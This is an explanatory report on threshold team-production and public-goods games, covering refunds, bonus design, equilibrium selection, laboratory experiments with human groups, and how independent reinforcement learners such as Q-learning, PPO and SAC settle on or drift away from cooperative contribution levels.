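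The streetlight game also has equilibria in which the light isn't built. If one neighbour gives nothing, the other won't pay the full $1 for a light worth 60 cents to them. But Bagnoli and Lipman argued that reasonable people should not end up in these equilibria. Offering more than 60 cents makes no sense, since a smaller offer is never worse and sometimes better. If each neighbour can count on the other to offer less than 60 cents, an offer of 40 cents or less can never secure the light. A somewhat larger offer might, and it costs nothing if it fails, because the collector returns the money. When Bagnoli and Lipman ruled out senseless offers, even as mistakes, and required each strategy to still be a best choice when others make small mistakes, only efficient outcomes remained.

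That argument depends on the refund, which the team game doesn't have. There, an agent that gives 50 while the others give nothing loses 50, so giving nothing is strictly better. This remains true if the others make small mistakes, so the zero equilibrium passes the test that eliminated its counterpart in the streetlight game.

Refunds can also add equilibria in which the project fails. Palfrey and Rosenthal (1984), in *Participation and the provision of discrete public goods*, studied a game in which each person either makes a fixed contribution or gives nothing, and the group gets the good if enough people contribute. When people don't randomise, every equilibrium without a refund is also an equilibrium with one, but the refund can add more. For example, if a project needs three contributors and only one comes forward, that person gets the contribution back and so gains nothing by withdrawing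 it, and nobody else can complete the project alone. In equilibria where people randomise, the refund raises the expected number of contributors.

In team production, a refund could also make free-riding more attractive, because a team that misses its bonus still has its output, whereas a streetlight fund that falls short provides no light. If the rules refunded every contribution after a miss, an agent could cut its contribution from 50 to just below 50, keep almost 100 in output and get its whole contribution back. The bonus would have to rise from 9.5 to 50 to prevent that. Many contributions, such as an afternoon of work at a repair shop, can't be refunded anyway.

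Unequal bonuses can also get rid of a bad equilibrium. *Incentives and Discrimination* (Winter, 2003) showed that the cheapest bonuses that make work the only equilibrium may differ even among identical workers. In the model, a project succeeds only if every task does, and a worker who shirks lowers the chance that their task succeeds. Winter's 2024 lecture slides include a case with three workers, an effort cost of about 1 each and tasks that succeed half the time without effort. In that case, the cheapest bonuses are about 8, 4 and 2.

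The worker offered 8 will work even if both others shirk, because working alone raises the project's chance of success from one in eight to one in four. Knowing this, the next worker needs only 4, and the last needs only 2, for a total of 14. Guaranteeing that everyone works with equal bonuses would cost 8 each, or 24 in total. If the employer accepts everyone working as one equilibrium among several, 2 each is enough.

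*Free-riding and Unequal Pay in Symmetric Teams* (Yildirim, 2023) reports that later models with complementary efforts support Winter's reasoning, but argues that unequal pay can have other causes. In Yildirim's model, efforts add up and workers are tempted to wait for one another to finish a project. The cheapest scheme can then be to pay one "leader" more for extra work and give the others smaller, equal bonuses.

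Winter's method can't remove the zero equilibrium from the team game because it depends on a lone worker being able to improve the chance of success. An agent whose teammates contribute nothing has no chance of reaching the threshold of 200, so even a bonus of 1,000 would make no difference. The method could work only if one agent could reach the threshold alone, or if the threshold were uncertain enough that one agent's contribution would improve the chance of reaching it.

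### Who pays for the bonus

In the payoff formula, the bonus comes from outside the team, since no agent's payoff falls to pay for it. With $b = 10$, the outside funder pays 40 in every round in which the team succeeds. Without counting the bonus, the four agents together gain 200 when each gives 50 instead of nothing, so they could in principle fund it themselves.

Whether that works depends on where the money goes after a failure. Suppose each agent pays a deposit of 10 before the round and gets it back only if the total reaches 200. If an outsider keeps the forfeited deposits, the incentive is the same as before. An agent that cuts its contribution from 50 to 19.8 raises its payoff from 50 to 59.5 but loses its deposit, which leaves it with 49.5, so it keeps contributing 50. However, a team that contributes nothing now loses 10 per agent, whereas before it broke even.

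If the team instead shares out the forfeited deposits equally, everyone gets 10 back whether or not the team meets the target. The agent that cut its contribution then keeps its 59.5, and cooperation is no longer an equilibrium. The same happens if the team funds each successful round's bonus by taking 10 from every agent's share of the output, because each agent then pays for its own bonus. As Holmström's theorem implies, the team as a whole must stand to lose the money.

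Human teams have trouble keeping to such an arrangement. Rasmusen points out that once output has fallen short, every member would rather cancel the contract and share the money than surrender it. An outsider with a right to the money would object, which is why Holmström gave that role to a manager or owner. But that outsider profits when the team fails, and so may try to make it fail. An outsider who pays the bonus is similarly tempted, because they keep the full 40 if the team just misses the threshold.

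## Which equilibrium do people settle on, and why?

With a bonus of 20, the four agents have several equilibria. They can give 50 each, split the 200 slightly unequally, or all give nothing. In 1988, the game theorists John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten set out two rules for predicting which equilibrium players will reach. One predicts the equilibrium that pays best, and the other predicts the safest. In a team with a threshold bonus, the two rules often give different predictions.

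### Payoff dominance and risk dominance

One equilibrium payoff-dominates another if every player earns more in it. Risk dominance depends on how much a player loses by being wrong about what the others will do. The difference is easiest to see if each agent can give only 50 or nothing.

If all four agents give 50, each earns 70: 100 in output, minus 50 in cost, plus the bonus of 20. If even one of them gives nothing, there is no output and no bonus, and anyone who gave 50 loses it. An agent that gives nothing earns 0 whatever the others do. Suppose that each teammate gives 50 with probability $q$, independently of the rest. All three give with probability $q^3$, so giving 50 pays on average if

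$$70\,q^3 - 50\,(1-q^3) > 0, \qquad\text{that is, if}\qquad q > \left(\frac{50}{120}\right)^{1/3} \approx 0.75.$$

An agent must therefore be about 75% confident in each of its teammates. In a team of ten with a threshold of 500, nine teammates have to contribute their share, and the required confidence in each rises to about 91%. The table gives the figure for other bonuses, keeping the threshold at 50 per member.

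| Bonus | Team of 2 | Team of 4 | Team of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.79 | 0.93 |
| 20 | 0.42 | 0.75 | 0.91 |
| 100 | 0.25 | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| 300 | 0.13 | 0.50 | 0.79 |

In a symmetric two-player game like this one, the risk-dominant equilibrium is the one whose action earns more against a partner who is equally likely to contribute or not. With a bonus of 20, giving 50 earns 10 on average against such a partner, so contributing is both the better-paid and the safer equilibrium. In a team of four, three teammates who each give half the time will all give only one time in eight, so an agent that gives 50 loses 35 on average. The zero equilibrium is then risk-dominant, although everyone would earn more in the other one. The bonus would have to exceed 300 to reverse this in a team of four, and 25,500 in a team of ten.

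Harsanyi and Selten thought payoff dominance should take priority over risk dominance when the two conflict, but Harsanyi reversed that order in 1995. Feige (2016), in *Voting and Equilibrium Selection in Threshold Public Goods Games*, turned Harsanyi's later method into a model of how often groups succeed. If contributing is worthwhile only when $q$ is above 0.75, which is a quarter of the possible range, the model gives the group a 25% chance of reaching the threshold. The chance is 9% for the team of ten. These numbers are more useful for ranking games than for forecasting results, since people's beliefs about each other may not be spread evenly over the range.

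### What the two-choice version leaves out

In the full game, an agent can hedge by giving a small amount. Suppose it is 75% confident that each teammate will give 50, so that giving 50 and giving nothing both earn it about zero on average. If it gives 6 instead, it collects about 60 in output when the other three all give 50 and loses only 6 otherwise, which earns it about 19 on average. Once small contributions are possible, giving the full 50 is the best choice only if the agent is about 91% confident in each teammate, even in a team of four.

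A teammate who holds back may also give a smaller amount rather than nothing. If one of the four gives 20 and the others give 50, the team misses its bonus, but each of the three who gave 50 still earns 29.5. So the two-choice version exaggerates how much a contributor loses when a teammate is cautious, and it hides the temptation to be cautious.

Feige's model also doesn't explain how members decide who gives how much. It assumes that they already agree on a split, usually an equal one, and decide only whether to honour it. Sometimes an equal split is impossible. In an experiment by Guillen and colleagues (2006), groups of five had to collect 31 units in whole numbers, although an equal split would have been 6.2 each, and contributions fell to zero within seven rounds. Feige points out that the experiment had no comparison group with a divisible target, so the indivisible target may not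 have caused the collapse.

### Distrust in larger groups

People in a team with a threshold might contribute too little because they hope to profit from others' work or because they doubt that the others will contribute. *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure* (Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil, 1990) used a game in which only the second reason applies. Groups of 14 to 16 students each chose a whole number from 1 to 7. A student's earnings rose with the group's lowest number and fell with the student's own number. This is the minimum rule again, so nobody can gain by choosing less than the rest. Each student earned $1.30 a round if all chose 7 and $0.70 if all chose 1, but a student who chose 7 when somebody else chose 1 earned only $0.10.

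About a third of the students chose 7 in the first round. After each round they learned the lowest number chosen in their group, and within a few rounds it was 1 in every group. By the tenth round, roughly seven in ten students chose 1. When two students played the same game together repeatedly, most pairs reached 7.

The two-choice calculation fits this difference. Someone deciding between 7 and 1 should choose 7 if the chance that everyone else does so is above one half. That requires more than 50% confidence in a single partner, or more than 95% confidence in each of 14 others. *An "Evolutionary" Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil's Experimental Results* (Crawford, 1991) likewise attributes the results to strategic uncertainty, which is doubt about what the other players will choose. Later coordination experiments gave more mixed results, so play does not always fall to the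 lowest choice.

Group size has a similar effect in threshold games when the comparison is fair. Feltovich and Grossman (2015) tested groups of 2 to 15 people. Each person could give either a full share or nothing, every share was needed, and contributions were not refunded. Larger groups succeeded less often. Offerman and colleagues (1996) had found the opposite, with groups of seven doing better than groups of five, but they required the same number of contributors in both, which made the target easier for the larger groups to reach. In a later paper, they reported that larger groups do worse when other things are equal.

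Group size seems to matter less when contributors get their money back if the target is missed. Bagnoli and McKee (1991) gave full refunds, and their groups of five and ten all reached the target by the final round. Rose and colleagues (2002) also offered refunds in a classroom experiment where a project needed 40 of 100 students to contribute, and 47 did. This evidence comes from only a few groups, but distrust should discourage contributions less when people lose nothing if the project fails.

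### Rewards, targets and refunds

Croson and Marks (2000) conducted a meta-analysis of earlier threshold experiments. Groups in these experiments typically reach the threshold 40% to 60% of the time. To compare rewards across studies, Croson and Marks used the step return, which is the total value of success to the group divided by the total contributions required. In the two-choice team game with a bonus of 20, success brings each member 120 for a contribution of 50, so the step return is 2.4.

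Groups succeeded significantly more often when the step return was higher, when they got refunds after a failure and when they could talk. They succeeded significantly less often when they had more members or when each member had to give everything or nothing. They also appeared to succeed less often when the target took up more of their total endowment, but this effect was not statistically significant. Feige notes that the result for talking comes from two treatments in a single study.

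The two-choice calculation predicts most of these effects, because a larger reward or a refund lowers the confidence a contributor needs. Individual experiments mostly support the prediction about rewards. Cadsby and Maynes (1998), for example, raised the value of success across four treatments without refunds, and success rose steadily. The exception is an experiment in which Czap and colleagues (2010) raised both the reward and the target, increasing the step return. People contributed more, as expected, but reached the higher target less often. A ratio of reward to cost apparently doesn't capture all of the difficulty of agreeing on a larger sum.

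Rauchdobler and colleagues (2010) had the same people choose a contribution for every possible target and found that the height of the target greatly affected the success rate. As the target rose, the success rate fell from 75% to 17% without refunds and from 73% to 27% with partial refunds. With full refunds, it was still 55% at the highest target.

Evidence on partial refunds is less consistent. In the two-choice team game, returning half of a failed contribution would lower the required confidence from 0.75 to 0.64, which should help somewhat. Isaac and colleagues (1989) found that groups with a half refund did no better than groups with none, though only two groups had that rule. Some groups in both of these conditions settled at zero contributions, but no group with a full refund did. Cartwright and Stepanova (2015) found that refunds made little difference when people had so much money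 to contribute that the target was easy to reach.

### Missed targets and bad memories

In *Productivity Under Group Incentives*, Nalbantian and Schotter (1997) tested a contract that Holmström had proposed, under which a team shares its revenue only if it meets a target. They put New York University students in teams of six. In every round, each student chose an effort from 0 to 100, at a cost that rose with the square of the effort. The team's output was the sum of the six efforts plus a random number between -40 and 40. Students saw their own effort and the team's output, but not each other's efforts.

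The team earned the most if everyone chose an effort of 75. But when members simply shared all the revenue, each did best by choosing 12.5, whatever the others did. Average effort in that version started at about 35 and fell to about 19 by round 25, much as contributions decline in a linear public-goods game.

Under the target contract, the team shared its revenue only if output reached 450, the amount produced when all six members chose an effort of 75. Otherwise each member received about 1 point, less the cost of their effort. Everyone choosing 75 was an equilibrium, but teams did not stay there. Output typically collapsed once a team had missed the target often enough. After allowing for how each team had started, Nalbantian and Schotter found that members of these teams put in about 17 units less effort in the last five rounds than members of teams whose target was their own past output.

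The payoffs help explain why. Because of the random number, a team whose members all chose 75 still missed the target about half the time, and in those rounds each member lost about 55 points. On average the good equilibrium paid 3.5 points a round, barely more than the 1.1 that a member got when nobody made an effort. The shirking equilibrium under plain revenue sharing paid about 17. This was a harsh test of a team target, but when Nalbantian and Schotter tried a target of 240 and a version without the random number, the target contract still did worse than a contest in which the losing team paid a transfer to the winning one.

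Teams that had first spent 25 rounds sharing revenue put in less effort under the target contract, in nearly every round, than teams that began with it. Across all the schemes that followed revenue sharing, teams whose average effort had ended below 10 started the next scheme about 19 units lower than teams whose average had ended in the thirties. A manager who introduces a bonus after a team has started free-riding may therefore get less effort from it than if the same bonus had been offered on the first day.

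Teams that switched from another scheme to revenue sharing, by contrast, soon shirked, however well they had worked together before. Nalbantian and Schotter argue that shirking is the dominant strategy under revenue sharing, and that this outweighs any trust a team has built up. Trust can matter under a target contract because each member's best choice there depends on what the others do.

Early luck may have lasting effects for the same reason. Feige describes experiments in which groups played under identical rules, yet some consistently reached the threshold while others fell to zero contributions and stayed there, so the payoffs alone can't explain the difference.

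### Talking and meeting

Face-to-face discussion has the clearest effect of any factor that leaves the payoffs unchanged. In a 1983 experiment by van de Kragt and colleagues, groups that could discuss their contributions beforehand almost always succeeded, while groups without discussion succeeded 61% to 73% of the time, depending on the target. Even people willing to contribute need to settle who will do so, and discussion lets them decide this together.

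Communication helps less when messages are more limited. Palfrey and Rosenthal (1991) let people signal only whether they intended to contribute. Players responded to the signals, but their groups were about as efficient as those without signals. Croson and Marks (2001) suggested a particular division to their groups, which helped a little when everyone had the same endowment and considerably more when endowments differed. That makes sense if people with equal endowments already expect an equal split. Feltovich and Grossman found that communication became less effective as groups grew.

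*Team Incentives and Lower Ability Workers* (Freeman, Pan and colleagues, 2022), a working paper from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, studied pay thresholds with real work. In the experiment, 248 students at Zhejiang University in China worked in pairs, moving sliders to the middle of a computer screen. Each pair divided its earnings equally, by individual output, or by giving everything to the more productive partner. In 75 of the 124 pairs, the partners were paid for the task only if their joint output reached a threshold, either the sum of their scores in an earlier trial or 10% more than that sum.

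Of the pairs with the easier threshold, 69% reached it, compared with 54% of those with the harder one. Under equal sharing, 72% of pairs succeeded, compared with 64% under individual pay and 56% under winner-takes-all. But the threshold had no significant effect on how much people produced. This is weak evidence against thresholds in general, because there was little free-riding to reduce. Partners could watch each other's output as they worked, and the less able ones worked harder when pay was shared equally, apparently because they didn't want to let their partners down.

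The threshold did change what the pairs talked about when they later chatted about how to divide their pay in another round. More than a quarter of the pairs with a threshold discussed cooperation, compared with 2 of the 49 pairs without one. The stronger partner taught the weaker one how to do the task better in 10 pairs with a threshold, but in only one pair without. Equal sharing was the choice of 35% of pairs with a threshold for the next round, compared with 16% of the others. The teaching that Freeman and colleagues observed isn't possible in the team game, where agents can raise output only by contributing more themselves.

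Even meeting without speaking may help. Chessa, Chessa and colleagues (2026), in *Avatar Exposure and Strategic Coordination in Virtual Reality*, put 94 pairs of people in separate rooms with headsets. Each person had five minutes to clear 56 items of virtual rubbish. An item was worth €0.20 in the general waste and €0.10 if correctly recycled, so recycling paid the individual less and took more effort. If the pair correctly recycled at least 84 items between them, each received a €10 bonus. Each could also earn €3 for clearing the whole room.

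Each partner earned €20 if both recycled 42 items and cleared their rooms, and €14.20 if both put everything in the general waste. Someone choosing between these plans does better on average by recycling if they think their partner is more than 42% likely to recycle, almost the same figure as for a team of two with a bonus of 20. Recycling was therefore both safer and better paid, at least for people who could finish in time.

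Half of the pairs first met as avatars, waved, and sorted shells and fish together without speaking. Each person then did the main task alone. Meeting gave people a much stronger sense of having shared a space with someone, but it had no significant effect on how many items they recycled or whether they reached the threshold. Yet the pairs that had met earned more, averaging €33.01 per pair compared with €28.91 for the others.

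Chessa and colleagues attribute the difference to better coordination, saying that pairs that had met wasted less effort on recycling beyond the threshold. This is unlikely to be the main reason, because the amounts are too small. A person gains 10 cents for each item thrown into the general waste instead of recycled. In the estimates most favourable to this explanation, people who had met put about two more items each in the general waste, which would add some 40 cents to a pair's earnings. The gap was about €4. Most of it must have come from the bonuses, so meeting may have helped pairs reach the threshold after all, and the experiment may have had too few pairs to detect this.

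People who found the virtual objects easy to handle recycled more items and were more likely to reach the threshold. Some pairs presumably missed the bonus because they were too slow or chose the wrong bins, even though both partners were trying to cooperate.

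## How do independent learners move through the game?

The people in those experiments knew the rules and could guess what others would do. An independent learner starts without either advantage, so its behavior depends on the rule it uses to choose its next contribution based on past rewards.

Pant and Yu's benchmark includes seven independent learners, among them versions of PPO and soft actor-critic (SAC) and one learner that anticipates its partners' updates. This section starts with Q-learning, which isn't one of the seven, because it is the simplest method to follow by hand. The bonus is 20 unless stated otherwise. Until the last part of the section, each round counts as a separate one-shot game, so agents don't react to the previous round.

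### Q-learning: a score for each level

A Q-learner keeps a running score for each action it can take. Let the agents choose among five levels: 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100. In the version that Zheng, Ou and colleagues (2026) describe in *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm*, an agent usually plays the level with the highest score, but with a small probability $\varepsilon$ it picks a level at random. It then updates the score of the level it played. In a game whose state never changes, the rule comes down to

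$$Q(a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(a) + \alpha\,r,$$

where $r$ is the reward and $\alpha$ is the learning rate. If the score for 50 is 40, $\alpha$ is 0.1 and giving 50 earns 70, the score rises to 43. (The full rule also adds an estimate of future reward, but here that is the same for every level and doesn't change their ranking.)

Over many rounds, each score approaches the average reward for that level, which depends on what the teammates do. The table gives the average for three kinds of teammates.

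| Agent gives | Teammates choose at random | Teammates each give 50 | Teammates each give 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.6 | 0 | 0 |
| 25 | 31.1 | 59.1 | 25 |
| 50 | 18.2 | 70 | 9.5 |
| 75 | 2.1 | 55.7 | -9.2 |
| 100 | -15.9 | 38.9 | -29.3 |

The jump in reward at the threshold causes no trouble here, because the agent only compares levels. If its teammates already give 50, it learns that 50 is best. But suppose all four agents begin by trying levels at random. Against random teammates, 25 earns 31.1 and 50 earns only 18.2, so all four learn to give 25. Once they do, the last column applies, and an agent that tries 50 earns 9.5 instead of 25. The team settles at 25 each and never gets the bonus. (It stops at 25 only because the next level down is zero, which wipes out the output. With finer levels, it would slide to the lowest positive one.)

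This mistake is called relative overgeneralisation. An agent scores each action by its average result against whatever its partners try, so an action that does fairly well against everything can score higher than one that does very well only when the partners choose the right action. This can happen even when agents have no conflict of interest, as in one game from Claus and Boutilier's 1998 paper, where two players always receive the same reward. The best pair of actions gives a reward of 11, but a player who chooses its half of that pair may get -30 if the partner chooses differently. Against a partner choosing at random among its three actions, that choice averages about -6, while a safe alternative never gives less than zero. Matignon, Laurent and Le Fort-Piat's 2012 survey of independent learners lists relative overgeneralisation among the main reasons they fail to coordinate, along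 with the disturbance that agents cause one another by exploring.

A team that reaches 50 can stay there if its agents don't explore too much. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2026) prove in *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* that a set of choices is a stable resting point for this kind of Q-learning if each agent's choice is strictly its best, given how the others behave. With the five levels above, everyone giving 50 meets this condition while $\varepsilon$ is below about 0.24. Above that, teammates explore so often that giving 25 is the better choice.

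A team in which no one contributes also passes the test. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, each agent in such a team tries a positive contribution in 8% of rounds, so all four do so together about once in 24,000 rounds. When fewer than four try it, each agent that does loses its contribution and earns nothing from it.

Too little exploration is also a problem because it can make cooperation look stable when it isn't. Geng and colleagues found this in a two-player game where cooperating costs $c$ and gives the partner $b$. Defecting always gives the higher payoff, yet agents with optimistic starting scores can keep cooperating most of the time if $\varepsilon < 1 - \sqrt{c/b}$. When the benefit is four times the cost, any $\varepsilon$ below one half allows this. The apparent cooperation comes from biased scores and disappears with more exploration.

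### Policy gradients: following a slope

The agents in the team game can give any amount from 0 to 100, which is awkward to handle with a table of scores. A policy-gradient method adjusts the policy directly instead. In the continuous tasks in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017), the policy is a normal distribution whose mean comes from a neural network. For the team game, we can reduce the policy to a mean contribution $m$ and a standard deviation $s$. The agent draws its contribution from that distribution each round, so $s$ is the amount of exploration noise.

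After a batch of rounds, the agent shifts its mean towards the draws that did better than expected. Each round pushes the mean by an amount proportional to

$$\frac{a-m}{s^2}\,(r-\bar r),$$

where $a$ is the contribution drawn, $r$ is the reward and $\bar r$ is the reward the agent expected. With $m = 50$ and $s = 5$, a draw of 54 that earns 10 more than expected pushes the mean up by 1.6 times the learning rate. A draw of 46 that earns 10 less pushes it up by the same amount. On average these pushes equal the slope of expected reward with respect to $m$, so the method climbs without ever seeing the payoff formula.

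PPO, which Schulman and colleagues introduced, limits how far one batch can move the policy. It compares the probability of each sampled action under the new policy with its probability under the old one, and removes the incentive to push that ratio outside a range such as 0.8 to 1.2. For a draw one standard deviation above the mean, the incentive to go further disappears once the mean has moved by about a fifth of $s$, or 1 unit when $s = 5$. The limit keeps learning steady but doesn't help the agent find which direction raises its reward. In tests on seven simulated robotics tasks, this version had an average score of 0.82, on a scale where a random policy scores 0. Without any limit, the average was -0.39.

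### The tipping point

The bonus is a step function, so its slope is zero except at a team total of exactly 200. An extra unit leaves the bonus at zero when the total is 190 and at 20 when the total is 210. Away from the threshold, the slope of an agent's payoff therefore depends only on output and cost. When all agents contribute equally, another unit returns 0.5 in output and costs 1, so the agent loses 0.5. An agent that followed this slope exactly would keep cutting its contribution, even when doing so took the total below the threshold.

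Exploration noise gives the bonus a slope by making it a matter of chance. Suppose each of the four agents draws its contribution independently from a normal distribution with mean $m$ and standard deviation $s$. The total is then normal with mean $4m$ and standard deviation $2s$, and the expected bonus is

$$E[B] = b\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{4m-200}{2s}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ gives the probability that a standard normal variable falls below a value. If one agent raises its own mean by a small amount while the others keep theirs, the expected bonus rises at the rate

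$$\frac{b}{2s}\,\varphi\!\left(\frac{2(m-50)}{s}\right),$$

where $\varphi$ is the height of the standard normal curve. The agent raises its mean if this rate exceeds 0.5 and lowers it otherwise.

With $b = 20$ and $s = 5$, the rate peaks at 0.80 when $m = 50$ and equals 0.5 at $m = 47.6$ and $m = 52.4$. Contributions rise between these two points, where another unit adds more to the expected bonus than it costs, and fall outside them. A team that starts at 80 therefore drifts down to 52.4 and stays there, collecting the bonus in about 83% of rounds. A team that starts at 48 climbs to 52.4, but one that starts at 47 keeps falling, so 47.6 is a tipping point.

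| Noise in each contribution ($s$) | Steepest slope of expected bonus | Tipping point | Stable point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.99 | 49.0 | 51.0 |
| 2 | 1.99 | 48.3 | 51.7 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 47.6 | 52.4 |
| 7 | 0.57 | 48.2 | 51.8 |
| 10 | 0.40 | none | none |

At $s = 10$, the slope of the expected bonus never reaches 0.5, so contributions drift down from every starting point. Yet everyone giving exactly 50 is still a Nash equilibrium of the game, because the bonus is 20 and the equilibrium requires only 9.53. The noise has the same effect as the uncertain threshold discussed earlier.

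These figures calculate output approximately, from the geometric mean of the average contributions, and ignore how noise affects it. The error is small. With noise, an extra unit returns about 0.502 instead of 0.5 at $s = 5$, which moves the two points by about 0.01. At $s = 10$ it returns about 0.508, and there are still no such points.

The basin of attraction of the bonus does not reach far below the threshold at any noise level. Its lower edge, the tipping point, is lowest at 47.6, when $s$ is about 4.8. In general, the lowest possible tipping point is about $50 - 0.12b$, so doubling the bonus to 40 would lower it only to about 45. A team that starts well below the threshold needs either a very large bonus or luck.

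Wang, Herbert and Gao (2024), in *Mollification Effects of Policy Gradient Methods*, give a general account of this trade-off for a single agent. Normally distributed noise in the policy smooths a jagged reward so that a gradient method can climb it, but too much noise can erase a good solution that occupies only a small region. *Structured Evolution with Compact Architectures for Scalable Policy Optimization* (2018) makes a similar point about noise added to a policy's parameters. The smoothed objective has a gradient everywhere, but its best point may be far from the original objective's best point.

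In the team game, smoothing can also create a resting point that isn't a Nash equilibrium. Suppose the bonus is only 5. An agent in a team giving 50 would gain by cutting its contribution to 19.8, because it would save more than it lost. But a policy-gradient agent with $s = 1$ never tries anything close to 19.8. The small cuts it does try risk losing the bonus, so the team can settle at 50.6. A Q-learner with the five levels would try 25, find that it earns 59 instead of 55, and stop contributing 50.

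Noise also removes the unequal splits. An extra unit from any agent raises the expected bonus by the same amount, because the bonus depends only on the total. But an agent that gives less than its teammates gets more output from that unit. Smaller givers therefore raise their contributions and larger givers cut theirs until all are equal. Near the stable point, the team corrects an unequal split about twenty times more slowly than an error in its total.

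Learners also adjust their noise during training. Above the threshold, a steadier agent is less likely to make the team miss the bonus. At the stable point with $s = 5$, an agent that cuts its own standard deviation by 1 raises its expected bonus by roughly 0.24. Below the threshold, more noise helps, because the team's best chance of reaching 200 is an unusually high draw. Wang and colleagues prove that a policy with this kind of noise can't be a strict local optimum if the agent can adjust the noise, so a policy that settles at such an optimum must have become deterministic. When a team's contributions are falling from a high level, the outcome depends on whether the noise shrinks before the mean passes the tipping point.

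### Soft actor-critic: noise by design

SAC doesn't let the noise disappear. Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications*, train an agent to maximise its reward plus a payment for randomness, measured by the entropy of its policy. A weight called the temperature sets how much that payment counts. Each step of training goes roughly as follows:

1. The agent draws a contribution from its policy and stores the result in a pool of up to a million past rounds.
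2. It takes a random sample of 256 rounds from the pool and uses them to train two networks, called critics, to predict the long-run reward of any contribution. It relies on the lower of their two predictions, because a single critic tends to be too optimistic.
3. It shifts its policy towards contributions that the critics rate highly, without letting the policy become too predictable.
4. It raises the temperature if the policy has become less random than a set target, and lowers it if the policy is more random than that.

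The policy follows the slope of the critics' predictions instead of estimating a slope from raw rewards. Noise in teammates' contributions makes those predictions smooth. If three teammates each average 50 with a standard deviation of 5, an agent that gives 40 gets the bonus 12% of the time, and one that gives 60 gets it 88% of the time. An accurate critic learns a gradual rise between the two, even though the bonus in any round is either 20 or nothing.

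The entropy target determines how much noise remains. Haarnoja and colleagues set it to minus the number of actions the agent controls, with each action scaled from -1 to 1. For one contribution between 0 and 100, this corresponds to a standard deviation of about 4.5. That happens to be close to the most favourable noise level when $b = 20$, and the tipping and stable points are again about 47.6 and 52.4. At this noise level, a stable point exists only if the bonus exceeds about 11. With a bonus of 10 there would be none, although giving 50 each would still be a Nash equilibrium.

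PPO has no such floor unless its objective includes an entropy term. Schulman and colleagues mention that option but didn't use it in their robotics comparison. So two teams that differ only in their learning algorithm can face different effective games. Their scores can also depend on the test method. Haarnoja and colleagues evaluated SAC using its mean action, without noise. A team at 52.4 misses about one bonus in six during training but would collect every one in such a test.

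### Teammates that keep changing

All of these methods falsely assume that the environment is stable, and researchers call the resulting problem non-stationarity. *The Evolutionary Dynamics of Independent Learning Agents in Population Games* (Hu, Leung and colleagues, 2020) notes that this problem invalidates many single-agent convergence guarantees. The paper adds that people still use independent learners because each agent can ignore how many others there are, which makes the method easy to scale.

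Non-stationarity means that agents act on old information. A Q-learner with $\varepsilon = 0.1$, $\alpha = 0.1$ and five levels tries each level other than its highest-scoring one about once in 50 rounds, and each score mostly reflects the last ten or so tries. Its score for contributing 50 therefore reflects how teammates behaved over about the past 500 rounds. If they recently started contributing 50, the score may not rise enough to change the agent's choice before they stop.

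SAC may keep out-of-date rounds much longer. A million stored rounds would cover 10,000 episodes of TeamProduction-v0, which last 100 rounds each. If the team has stopped earning the bonus, the critics will still be learning from rounds in which it did, and may keep an agent contributing for a while. The same delay would slow a recovery. PPO avoids this problem by discarding its data after each update, but each update can then use only the latest batch.

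A small batch of rounds may not be enough to show an agent which way to move, because its reward mixes its own effect with everyone else's (the credit assignment problem). At $m = 50$ and $s = 5$, an agent's true slope is 0.30 in favour of giving more. The estimate from a single round has a standard deviation of about 2.2, mostly because the bonus switches on and off with the team's total. The agent must average about 56 rounds to bring that standard deviation down to the size of the slope, and even then it will move the wrong way about one time in six.

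Larger teams make this worse. When ten agents share a threshold of 500, with $k = 2$ and $b = 20$ as before, the total varies more, so one agent's unit changes the chance of a bonus less. At $s = 5$, the slope of the expected bonus peaks at 0.50. Each agent also gets back only a fifth of what its unit costs, which raises the net private cost from 0.5 to 0.8. A stable point exists only if $s$ is below about 3.2, compared with about 8 in a team of four.

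### What convergence theory guarantees

There are convergence results for independent learners in one class of games, and the team game belongs to it. In a potential game, a single function tracks every agent's incentives: when one agent changes its action, the function changes by exactly as much as that agent's payoff. Here, every agent gets the same output share and the same bonus, and only the cost is private, so the function is

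$$P = k\,(a_1a_2\cdots a_n)^{1/n} + B - c\,(a_1+a_2+\cdots+a_n).$$

An agent that raises its own payoff also raises $P$. Leonardos, Overman, Panageas and Piliouras proved in 2021 that in potential games, including versions with changing states, agents that each follow their own policy gradient in small enough steps get close to a Nash equilibrium. The number of steps they need grows only polynomially with the accuracy required. The agents don't have to communicate or know that they are in a potential game.

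The theorem does not determine which equilibrium the agents reach, and the shape of $P$ favors the one where nobody contributes. If all four agents give $m$, then $P$ is $-2m$, plus 20 if $m$ is at least 50. It equals 0 when nobody contributes and -80 when everyone gives 50. As $m$ falls, $P$ rises, except for a drop of 20 just below $m = 50$. The threshold equilibrium can therefore stop a team whose contributions are falling from a high level, but it can't raise the contributions of a team already below it. The bonus would have to exceed 100 for $P$ to be higher at the threshold equilibrium than at zero. Each agent's moves increase $P$, but $P$ is not the group's total payoff, which counts the output and the bonus four times, while $P$ counts them once.

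The theorem also assumes that agents choose from a finite set of actions and that their policies can give each action any probability. An agent restricted to a normal distribution with fixed noise instead climbs a version of $P$ smoothed by that noise, so the team with $s = 10$ can leave a Nash equilibrium and the team with a bonus of 5 can settle at a point that isn't one.

### Luck, history and learning speed

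When several outcomes are stable, the one that learners reach depends partly on sampling noise. Geng and colleagues simulated Q-learners in a stag hunt, a two-player game in which mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both equilibria. Teams that started at defection moved to cooperation sooner when they learned from smaller batches, because noisier updates more easily pushed them out of the defection equilibrium.

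Noise can move agents out of cooperation as well as into it. Geng and colleagues found that when exploration is rare, agents spend more time cooperating if cooperation is the risk-dominant choice. Cooperation is not risk-dominant in the two-choice version of the team game with a bonus of 20. Escaping free-riding should also be harder with continuous contributions, since a team near zero would need a long run of mistaken updates by all four agents to reach 47.6.

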